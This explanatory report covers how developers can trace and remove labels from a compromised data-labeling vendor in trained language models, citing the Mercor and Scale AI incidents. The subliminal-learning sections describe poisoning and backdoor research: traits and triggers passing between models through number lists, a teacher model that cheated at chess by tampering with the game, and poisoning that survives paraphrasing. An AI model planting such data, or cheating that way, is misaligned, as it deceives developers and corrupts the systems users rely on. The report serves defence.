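# Tracing and removing a compromised vendor's contributions from trained models

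## How outside labels enter a model and how a vendor can be compromised

A labeling vendor recruits and pays people to produce training material for AI models. A "label" here is any human contribution to training, whether a demonstration, a preference between two answers, a rating, a grading scheme or a correction. Developers of large language models buy much of their human feedback from these vendors, which often subcontract part of the work. After training a model, a developer may learn that a vendor had an intruder in its systems, a saboteur on its staff, or workers who faked their answers. The developer then has to find the labels that the vendor handled, estimate how they affected the model, and decide whether to retrain the model, alter it in place or restrict its use.

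Labeling has come to rely more on experts. Scale AI, long the leading vendor, started with large numbers of contractors who tagged text and images, and Fortune (2025) described its gradual move to better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced training. Mercor, a rival founded in 2023, sells assessments of models' answers by lawyers, doctors and researchers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

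### What training does with a label

Vendors' labels mostly enter a model during post-training, the stages after general pretraining when a developer shapes how the model behaves. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the work that Mercor supports.

In supervised fine-tuning, a worker writes a demonstration of how a good assistant would answer a prompt, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that demonstration. If it contains a falsehood, training makes the falsehood more probable too.

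Preference pairs work less directly. A worker reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula then puts the chance that a person prefers A at σ(1), or about 73%. If the recorded choice is A, training widens the gap between the scores, with a push proportional to the remaining 27%. If someone has flipped the record to B, training narrows the gap, and the push is proportional to 73%. A flipped preference therefore pulls hardest where the reward model already had the order right. Afterwards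 the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the preferences. They keep the same formula but replace the score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the main model divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. A flipped preference then affects the main model directly, rather than through a reward model.

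The newest kind of order is for graded tasks. An expert writes a task and either a checkable answer or a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should cover and the weight of each. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times. A grader, often another model, scores each attempt against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Vendors have also begun to offer simulated software environments where models can practice whole tasks. 茄子 reported that Mercor bought Deeptune, a designer of such environments, in July 2026.

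One label can thus affect training much more than another. A bad demonstration is one text among thousands, but a bad line in a rubric causes the grader to misgrade every attempt it marks against that line, and a distorted reward model scores answers that no worker ever read.

### From the developer to the worker

A developer might want people with accounting degrees to compare a certain number of answers to tax questions. It sends this specification to its direct supplier, the tier-one vendor. The vendor turns it into projects with written instructions and recruits workers, or hands some of the projects to a tier-two subcontractor with its own workforce. A worker does each task, and a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects the result. The finished labels go back up the chain, and each firm along the way may filter, edit and merge them. The developer filters them again and mixes them with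 data from other sources.

A subcontractor's labels may sit in a file that carries only the tier-one vendor's name. The developer can separate them only if someone kept lineage records, which link each label to its author, the author's firm and the training runs that used it. The company that held those records may no longer exist. Sama, which once labeled data for Meta and OpenAI, is winding down its operations and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in November (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

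Labeling can take place on the customer's platform or the vendor's. Mercor says many of its customers run their own labeling platforms, which Mercor's experts log in to. The customer then holds the labels from the start. A vendor that runs the platform itself holds the labels until delivery, and anyone who breaks into its systems before then may find them.

### Theft, tampering and bad work

A vendor can be "compromised" in at least three senses, and the remedy depends on which one applies. In a breach of confidentiality, someone copies data, such as workers' passports, a customer's instructions or the labels themselves. In a breach of integrity, someone deliberately changes labels to make the model behave differently. In a failure of quality, which is more ordinary, workers are careless, unqualified or trying to get paid without doing the work.

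Theft alone doesn't change the model, because the developer trains on the same data it would have used anyway. It harms the people whose details are exposed and the developer, whose methods a competitor may read. Tampering and bad work do put bad data into the model, though they probably leave different traces. Spam tends to be scattered and is often easy to recognize, while a saboteur has a specific target and every reason to write labels that pass review. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in the ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes an adversary poisoning a private dataset by modifying the labels that an outside labeling service produces, but it names no case.

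A data theft raises the possibility of tampering, because credentials that let an intruder read a database often let the intruder write to it as well. The developer has to find out what permissions the stolen credentials carried, which labels they gave access to during the intrusion, and whether an earlier copy exists for comparison. A label's exposure depends on where it was stored at the time more than on when it was written. Even a label from the previous year is exposed if it was still waiting on the vendor's server. A label that the developer had already copied to its own storage is safe from that intruder, unless the stolen credentials also gave access to that storage. The affected set consists of everything the compromised firm could have altered, whether or not it did.

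### The Mercor breach, March and April 2026

The breach at Mercor started two steps away from the company, in a security scanner called Trivy. Attackers compromised Trivy on March 19, 2026, according to a Datadog analysis reported by TechInformed. The makers of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services, ran Trivy automatically in their build process without specifying a fixed version. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief believe that the compromised scanner had access to the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and that the attackers used these to release two malicious versions on March 24, the first at 10:39 UTC (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). PyPI, the public repository for Python software, quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

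The malicious versions searched for secrets on any machine that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens. The episode matters here because such credentials can confer write access.

Mercor was one of the firms that installed a bad version. It confirmed at the turn of the month that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. The extortion group Lapsus$ had meanwhile claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, which SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) itemized as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Some outlets repeated the four-terabyte figure as fact, but TechRepublic's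 *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor had not validated it.

Most of what Mercor has confirmed dates from June 25, 2026, when it closed its investigation. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, says that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data from them. In a public statement on June 25, Mercor (2026) said that "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information exposed. It said the effect on customer information was also very limited because so many customers work on their own platforms.

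Neither document covers whether the intruder could change data, or whether anyone checked. Mercor told each customer separately what the investigation had found for that customer, so a developer may well have received an answer in private. The public record establishes six days of access and a theft, but it does not establish whether the labels were altered.

Mercor's customers were reportedly worried about their secrets being exposed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Wired first reported, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) tied the pause to the possible exposure of labeling protocols and training strategies. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its proprietary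 training data had leaked. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. This seems inconsistent with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, though perhaps Mercor no longer counted Meta among them.

By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the exposed data and over how it monitors its contractors and shares their information, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims as speculative. Investors do not seem to have been much deterred. In November, the company's chief executive announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025, in *Organizing human intelligence for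 the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

### The Scale AI disclosures of 2025

Two unflattering accounts of Scale AI appeared in 2025, after Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the company. One was about quality, and the other was about confidentiality but also revealed an opening for tampering, which received less attention.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about Bulba Experts, a program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning. Google was Scale's customer, and Scale used independent contractors through two platforms it owns, Remotasks and Outlier. Several layers therefore separated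 Google from the person typing, even without an outside subcontractor. A former queue manager at Remotasks told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees that clients had asked for, and that Scale's allocation team once moved 800 spammers into the manager's group. Some workers whom Scale caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale rejected the story as full of inaccuracies and said it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." The two accounts are partly compatible, because a vendor's filter can catch spam even when it has overrun a project. Nobody has made public how much spam reached Google or whether Google trained on it, and the former workers were unlikely to know.

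The second account came from Business Insider in June 2025. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) relayed its finding that Scale had managed work for large customers in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages and found at least seven confidential manuals on Google's chatbot Bard, labeled audio clips for Meta, and 700 prompts for an xAI project. They also found spreadsheets that listed contractors by email address and marked some as cheating. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not reply.

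For a developer with a trained model, edit access to the documents is a greater worry than the leak that most coverage focused on. Someone who changes a project's instructions can distort the work of every honest worker who follows them, and the resulting labels will be recorded under those workers' names. There is no report that anyone did this at Scale. OpenAI's departure is not evidence of it either, since OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months before the documents came to light, as Fortune noted.

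The Mercor incident was a confirmed theft, and it is unclear whether the thieves also had write access. The Scale incidents were a disputed failure of quality and a set of editable files. None of these is a known case of sabotage. There appears to be no public case in which a developer found that someone had maliciously altered a vendor's labels, traced them, and removed their effect from a deployed model. Such tampering may still have happened. A developer that discovered it would have little reason to announce it, and one that lacked the records might never discover it. Without a public case, the evidence on remedies has to come from experiments in which researchers plant the bad data themselves and know exactly where it is.

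### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer post-trains a model on 400,000 labels. Vendor V supplied 60,000 of them, and V's subcontractor S handled 6,000 of those. The developer then learns that S was compromised. The example assumes the worst case, in which S manipulated all 6,000. The developer can identify 4,800 of these from surviving records.

| Labels | Number | Share of all labels |
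|---|---|---|
| Whole post-training set | 400,000 | 100% |
| Supplied by vendor V | 60,000 | 15% |
| Touched by subcontractor S, all manipulated | 6,000 | 1.5% |
| Identified from records | 4,800 | 1.2% |
| Manipulated but not identified | 1,200 | 0.3% |

The identified fraction α is the share of the manipulated labels that the developer has found, here 4,800 / 6,000 = 0.8. A real developer would know the 4,800 but could only estimate the 6,000, and therefore α, unless something like an invoice from S gave the total.

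The missing 1,200 are among V's other 55,200 labels, about one in every 46. A random sample of 100 would contain about two on average, and a reviewer might not recognize them. The developer could instead discard everything V supplied, which would remove all 6,000 but also 54,000 sound labels.

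## What counts as a vendor's contribution

The labels that the compromised firm's own workers wrote are the easiest contributions to count. A firm such as S, the subcontractor in the invented example, usually does other work too, and much of it appears under someone else's name.

S's staff may review other firms' labels and so decide which ones enter the training set. They may also edit labels, settle disagreements between other workers, or select which finished items go to the developer. They may write the prompts that other workers answer or the guidelines they follow. Vendors commonly mix in test questions with known answers and stop giving work to people who miss too many. If S supplied those answers, it influenced who did the labeling.

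Selection can count as a contribution even though the person selecting adds nothing to the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's behavior through selection alone. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to continue lists with uniformly random numbers, so no biased author shaped the data. They then hid 27% of the numbers from training, choosing those they predicted would steer the model away from elephants. The share of answers that named the elephant as a favorite animal rose from 17% to 80%, while hiding a random 27% barely changed the share. Choosing the numbers well required a copy of the model that had already trained on the full lists. When they used the model as released to make the predictions, the share rose only to between 25% and 28%.

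A vendor would rarely have a copy of the developer's own model, but it may not need one. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) picked subsets of real preference datasets that led models to adopt a persona or to reply in a language absent from the data. The same subset worked on models with different architectures. Any data S selected therefore belongs in the affected set, even if honest people wrote all of it.

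### The lineage graph

A directed graph can represent all of these contributions. Its nodes are labels, guidelines, datasets, models and decisions. An arrow runs from A to B when someone used A to produce, change or choose B.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of this kind for public post-training datasets. They started from 83 widely used datasets, traced what each was made from, and arrived at 430 datasets joined by 971 arrows. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math. The questions came in with upstream data and were not added by the dataset's makers. A compromised label can spread the same way, through people who have never heard of the firm that wrote it.

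D is the set of everything S could have altered directly, including labels, guidelines and test items. The affected set consists of every training item that is in D or can be reached from D by following the arrows forward. Items that a model or process produced along the way are derived data, and any model along the way is an affected model.

Whether a changed label affects a model also depends on timing. Security investigators build similar graphs from computer logs, in which each event is an arrow between, say, a program and a file. *ProGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines a later event as dependent on an earlier one if the earlier arrow ends where the later one begins and the earlier event started before the later one finished. The equivalent rule for labels is that a model is downstream of a change only if it read the label after the change. A model that trained on an earlier,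 intact copy is not affected through that label.

Suppose S wrote a single preference label, p, and the developer used it as follows.

| Node | What went into it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label p | S's work | Affected set, direct |
| Reward model | p and 99,999 preferences from other firms | Affected model |
| 2 million scored answers | Scores from the reward model | Affected set, derived |
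| Final model | Reinforcement learning on the scored answers | Affected model |
| 500,000 synthetic demonstrations | Text that the final model wrote | Affected set, derived |
| 200,000 further human labels | Work by firms with no link to S | Outside |
| Second model | The synthetic demonstrations and the further labels | Affected model |

Deleting p changes only the first row. The reward model and everything downstream of it keep whatever they learned from p. The graph also doesn't reflect quantity, so one label in 100,000 is enough to put half a million demonstrations in the affected set. A path means only that S's work could have had an effect, and the developer needs a separate estimate of how large it was.

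### Hard cases

Suppose that S cast one of three votes on which of two answers was better, and the developer trained on the majority's choice. S's vote decided the result only when the other two voters split. If each of them picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently, they split with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so S decided about a third of the items. A developer that kept the individual votes can exclude the other two-thirds from S's contributions. It cannot do so if the other voters saw S's vote first, or if training treated a three-to-zero result as more certain than a two-to-one result, because S's vote then mattered even when the others agreed.

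A label that S wrote and another firm corrected stays in the set, because the corrector was probably looking for mistakes and left whatever looked fine. The label drops out only if the second firm discarded S's answer and wrote a new one without relying on it. Even then, it stays in if S wrote the prompt. When S corrected someone else's label, the developer may be able to restore the earlier version.

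A pair in which S wrote only the losing answer is less obvious, because nobody wants the model to imitate that answer. It still affects training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that trains the main model on preferences without a reward model, the update for a winning answer w and a losing answer l is proportional to

σ(s(l) − s(w)) × [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)].

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise what follows it, and s is the score based on probability ratios described earlier. The losing answer appears both in the term that lowers its probability and in the weight on the whole update. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the winning answers matter far more. When they held the winning answers fixed and varied the quality of the losing ones, performance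 changed little. That is a reason to review such pairs later, but not to leave them out, because the study varied quality, and a saboteur who writes losing answers can influence what the model learns to avoid.

Work from before the suspected date of compromise still belongs in the set if the developer had not yet copied it when the compromise began. The start of a compromise can be hard to date. Logs may establish when an intruder gained access. For a dishonest employee, the hiring date is a safer start than the date of the first bad label anyone noticed. Careless work may have no start date.

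The last case is an evaluation set that S labeled and the developer used to choose which of several candidate models to release. No model trained on it, so its items are not in the affected set. The released model is still downstream of S because S's labels helped the developer choose it, and any training data that model later generated is downstream of S too. Deleting S's training labels would not undo that choice. The developer can instead rescore the saved candidates on a test that S had no part in. If the same model wins, S's influence on the choice no longer matters.

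Damage from test items for workers is harder to repair. If a project lost good workers because of S's answer key, the labels they would have written don't exist, and the developer cannot recover them by deleting anything.

### Derived data and subliminal learning

Reading derived data and discarding whatever looks wrong is a poor way for a developer to decide what to keep. Research on subliminal learning has shown that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

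Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 preprint and then in Nature. They instructed a "teacher", GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered these to remove any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on what remained. The student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher produced code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

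The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and a simple calculation suggests why. Let the base model have parameters θ and the teacher θ + εd, where εd is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about εJd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that starts at θ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJd. Since dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² is never negative, the step never moves the student away from the teacher along d, even if every input is a list of numbers. This doesn't guarantee that the student picks up the trait. A student with other starting parameters lacks this built-in tendency, because the same d would change its outputs differently.

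*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that a shared starting point is necessary. Later experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used numbers to pass animal preferences between many pairs of small models, and compared each student with controls that had learned from neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
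|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak, with some exceptions. The largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither starting parameters nor data order was 61.1 points.

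Other replications also found an uneven effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B but found it weaker on Gemma and almost absent on Ministral. On Qwen, a teacher that favored Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming Trump from 0.06% to 78%, but students named some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

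In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw the effect only with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get it by training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so "artifact" is probably too strong. Nief and colleagues also showed that a tester could easily miss the trait. One of their students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its fine-tuning and in 12.9% with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%.

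Traits more worrying than a favorite animal can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. This is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In several of these experiments, the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which carry more information than finished text. A developer that distills its own models has these probabilities, but an outsider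 who receives only text does not.

These results are strong evidence against filtering derived data by content. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from a neutral model's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These draws still carried 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. When the signal lies in frequencies across thousands of lists, a filter has no individual bad list to remove.

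Rewriting the data isn't a reliable fix either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted traits that survived 11 defenses, including having another model paraphrase every sample.

Training a test model on the suspect batch alone could also mislead, because a batch that looks harmless in isolation may be harmful in the mixture the developer actually used. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a German-speaking teacher write 5,000 number lists for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. They think the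 clean lists gave the model a contrast, from which it learned to connect German with the name. The effect disappeared when they removed the name from the poisoned lists. They found the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding clean images raised the error rate on marked digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

### How far the set should reach

The argument for a broad definition is that any manipulated item the definition excludes stays in training and can keep doing harm. Models also often learn from other models' outputs, and Cloud and colleagues warned that data generated by a misaligned model might pass the misalignment to its successors, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. This argument holds only if enough of the harm survives each step from one model to the next to matter. Subliminal learning makes that plausible for one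 step between models with the same base. But the teacher models in the subliminal learning experiments had strong traits, whereas a model trained on a few bad labels may have acquired little to pass on.

The argument for a narrow definition is practical. If a developer uses each model to write data for the next, full reachability counts every later model as affected, including a replacement that trains on the old synthetic data. Security investigators call the same problem dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024) attributes it to the cautious assumption that each input to a long-running program is a cause of all its later outputs, which creates many false dependencies. It is easy to make the same assumption about a trained model, treating each piece of training data as a cause of all its outputs. In one attack that *SPARSE* (2024) analyzes, tracing back from a single event produced a graph with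 about 200,000 arrows, of which about 22 were critical.

A narrow definition assumes that someone can pick out those 22. Investigators have file names, process names and data volumes to work with, but Shao and colleagues still caution that existing methods of weighting the arrows don't work for every attack. The connections inside a language model have no comparable information attached. A clean behavioral test of the first model also doesn't show that the data it wrote is safe, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

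The developer is therefore better off starting with the broad set and removing items only because of how they were produced, such as when a vote could not have changed the result or an intact earlier copy exists. The remaining items will often be too much to discard, so the developer needs to prioritize them. Synthetic data from an affected model ranks near the top if the next model shares that model's base, and lower if it doesn't.

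## Records that link each label to a worker, a vendor tier and a training run

A developer can draw the lineage graph only if someone recorded, at the time, who did what to each label. A single "author" field would miss the labels that S only reviewed, edited or stored.

### The fields of a lineage record

The record below is for one of S's 6,000 labels in the invented example. The label is a preference between two answers to a tax question. The last column lists who can observe each fact directly, which matters once one of the firms is under suspicion.

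| Field | Example | Direct observer |
|---|---|---|
| Label identifier | L-283117, never reused | Developer |
| Content | Prefers answer A to answer B on prompt P-9042 | V, which runs the platform |
| Content hash | 7c1e…a9 at submission, e204…5b after the edit | V |
| Worker | Pseudonym w-58f1 | S |
| Employer at each tier | S (tier two), under contract to V (tier one) | S and V |
| Tool and account | V's web platform, account a-7714 | V |
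| Time of submission | May 6, 14:02 UTC | V |
| Guidelines | Tax comparison guide, version 4, by V | V |
| Reviewer | w-20c9, employed by V, accepted the label | V |
| Edits | May 7: w-31d0 at V fixed a typo in the prompt | V |
| Custody | V's server May 6–19, developer's storage from May 19 | V, then the developer |
| Dataset version | PREF-12 | Developer |
| Training run and step | Reward model RM-7, step 1,412, June 3 | Developer |

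The identifier can't depend on the label's text or its position in a file, since both can change. The content hash, a short code computed from the label, lets the developer check whether a run read the label before or after an edit. The record includes a custody field because an intruder on V's server would not appear as an author or reviewer.

If the order in which a run reads its data depends only on the dataset version, the code and a random seed, the developer can save those three and later work out which training step used a given label, instead of logging every label at every step. Any checkpoint from before the first affected step is clean, so the developer may be able to restart from there. For reinforcement learning, the record of the main model's run also has to name the reward model, RM-7, as the source of its scores. Otherwise the developer can't trace the label to the main model.

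Suppose the developer keeps one table of events, with a row for each time a firm wrote, reviewed, edited or held a label, and another table of uses, with a row for each time a run read one. The query is then short:

```
SELECT e.label_id, u.run, MIN(u.step) AS first_step
FROM events e
LEFT JOIN uses u
  ON u.label_id = e.label_id AND u.read_at > e.began_at
WHERE e.firm = 'S'
GROUP BY e.label_id, u.run;
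```

The query lists every label with an event under S's name, every run that read the label after that event began, and the first step at which the run read it. For the record above, it returns label L-283117, run RM-7 and step 1,412. The left join also keeps labels that no run has read yet, which the developer will want to set aside before the next run.

Guidelines and answer keys need separate records. If S had written version 4 of the tax guide, the developer would have to add every label made under that version to the query's results. The query returns only direct contributions, so the developer still has to follow the lineage graph from those contributions to the derived data.

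### Where the chain breaks

With complete records, the query would return all 6,000 of S's labels, but in the example it returns 4,800. The other 1,200 could be missing for the following reasons.

| What happened | Labels missing from the result |
|---|---|
| S's workers used accounts registered to V | 450 |
| A model rewrote the labels, and the software gave them new identifiers | 350 |
| Merging kept S's text under another firm's identifier | 200 |
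| V deleted its records when its contract with S ended | 200 |

A subcontractor can be invisible to a vendor's customers even when the vendor's platform works as intended. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers accounts that a "business partner" sets up for workers. The partner's administrator may be able to see and control the account's information, and workers must ask the administrator to correct or delete it. The policy lets Scale share a worker's name, location and qualifications with customers, but it does not list the partner among those details. If the partner were the compromised firm, it might also have controlled the account details investigators wanted to rely on.

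Even a verified account may not identify the person doing the work. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, one of Scale's platforms. Outlier pays according to local wages, so people in Kenya or India buy or rent accounts from Europeans and North Americans. They connect through residential proxies, which make their traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident let a dealer open an account in his name, and stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. Under a Romanian alias, the reporters offered to let others work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six interested people in Kenya, one of whom said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%.

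Much of this evidence consists of screenshots and what dealers and workers said about themselves. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 and got nothing. But one man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the practice exists and Outlier catches some of it. Outlier did not directly tell AlgorithmWatch whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it looks for fraud in real time. A lineage record for a rented account would name the wrong worker and perhaps the wrong employer.

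Worker identifiers can also become unreliable without fraud. A vendor that moves to a new platform may issue everyone a new number, or give a departed worker's number to a new one. A banned worker may sign up again. In each case, the developer can't group one person's work under one pseudonym unless the vendor kept a list of old and new numbers.

When the developer's software merges near-identical labels, it can lose information about their sources. It might keep the longer text with the older identifier, and so attribute S's words to another firm. It might also store only the majority's choice and discard the individual votes. Rewriting makes labels even harder to find by hash, because a model that only corrects the grammar still changes the hash completely. The rewritten label stays in the affected set, so the developer should store the original's identifier and the name of the rewriting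 model with the new text.

Losing records to deletion at the end of a contract is easier to prevent. The developer can require the vendor to deliver the lineage records with the labels, so that the developer has a copy if the vendor's is later deleted or lost.

### Signatures, hashes and append-only logs

Several cryptographic tools can detect later changes to a record, and all of them rely on hash functions. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

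A batch manifest accompanies a delivery and lists the identifier and hash of every label in that delivery. The vendor signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later alters, removes or adds a label, the batch no longer matches its manifest.

V can also send the hashes before the labels, which commits V to the labels without revealing them. A preference label has only two possible values, so anyone who knew the prompt and the answers could hash both versions and see which one matched. V prevents this by adding a long random number to each label before hashing it and disclosing the number later.

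An append-only log extends the commitment to everything recorded so far. In the simplest version, V computes a running value

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ),

where H is the hash function, eₙ is the newest entry and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. A change to an old entry changes every later value. Large logs usually use a tree instead, in which V hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single "root" remains. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

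H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, V supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and the developer recomputes the root from these two hashes and the entry. In a log of all 60,000 of V's labels, a proof for one entry contains at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

V can still rewrite its own "append-only" log and compute a new root. Others will notice only if someone outside V kept the old root, so V has to give each root to the developer or a third party as it is computed.

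The Mercor breach left it unclear whether anyone had changed the labels, and roots of this kind could help answer that question. If a vendor's customers hold a root from the day before an intrusion, they can check every older label against it. Labels that workers wrote during the intrusion would remain in doubt.

Government guidance already recommends much of this. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls for a signed, append-only ledger of changes to data. The guidance explicitly covers data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The original data should be signed, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. The developer should also verify the database before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the database. The guidance recommends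 quantum-resistant signatures, which is sensible for records that may have to be verified years later.

None of these tools can show that an entry was true when someone made it. If a worker at S deliberately marks the worse answer, the log will preserve the false label unchanged. The same guidance notes that content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to media files, don't establish whether the content is true. The tools also can't reveal a label that S never logged. They can show that an entry existed by the time someone else received the root, but not when S wrote it.

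An intruder who steals V's signing key can sign altered batches in V's name. Malware like the malicious LiteLLM versions might find the key on an ordinary server, so V should keep it in separate hardware that signs data without releasing the key.

### When the compromised firm wrote the record

If S's own records list a label as S's work, the developer should put it in the affected set. If they attribute a label to someone else, the developer shouldn't leave it out on that basis alone, because a saboteur could disown its labels. A saboteur could also claim labels it never touched, to make the cleanup more expensive or to get another firm's good work thrown away, but that would waste money without leaving bad data in the model.

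The developer can corroborate a record with anyone who independently observed the same fact. Only S knows which employee was using an account. If V runs the platform, it can observe the account, the network address and the time. Because S had an incentive to bill for all its work, invoices are a useful check on the total, though not on individual labels.

Without an invoice, the developer can estimate the gap by auditing a sample. Suppose it draws 300 labels at random from V's other 55,200 and checks each against platform logs that S could not alter. If 1,200 of S's labels are missing, it should find six or seven of them. Finding seven would give an estimate of about 1,290 missing labels, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 500 to 2,600. The identified fraction α would then be between 0.65 and 0.9, a wide range for deciding whether to retrain. Finding none would be reassuring but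 not conclusive, because it would happen about 6.5% of the time even if 500 were missing.

If V itself is compromised, its platform logs are suspect too. The developer can then rely only on its own records of what arrived and when, and on any roots it received before the compromise began. Unless the developer can use these to rule out some of the labels, all 60,000 belong in the affected set.

### What existing schemes record

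Several organizations have published schemes for describing where data came from. Most were designed for whole datasets and offer limited help in finding one firm's labels within a dataset.

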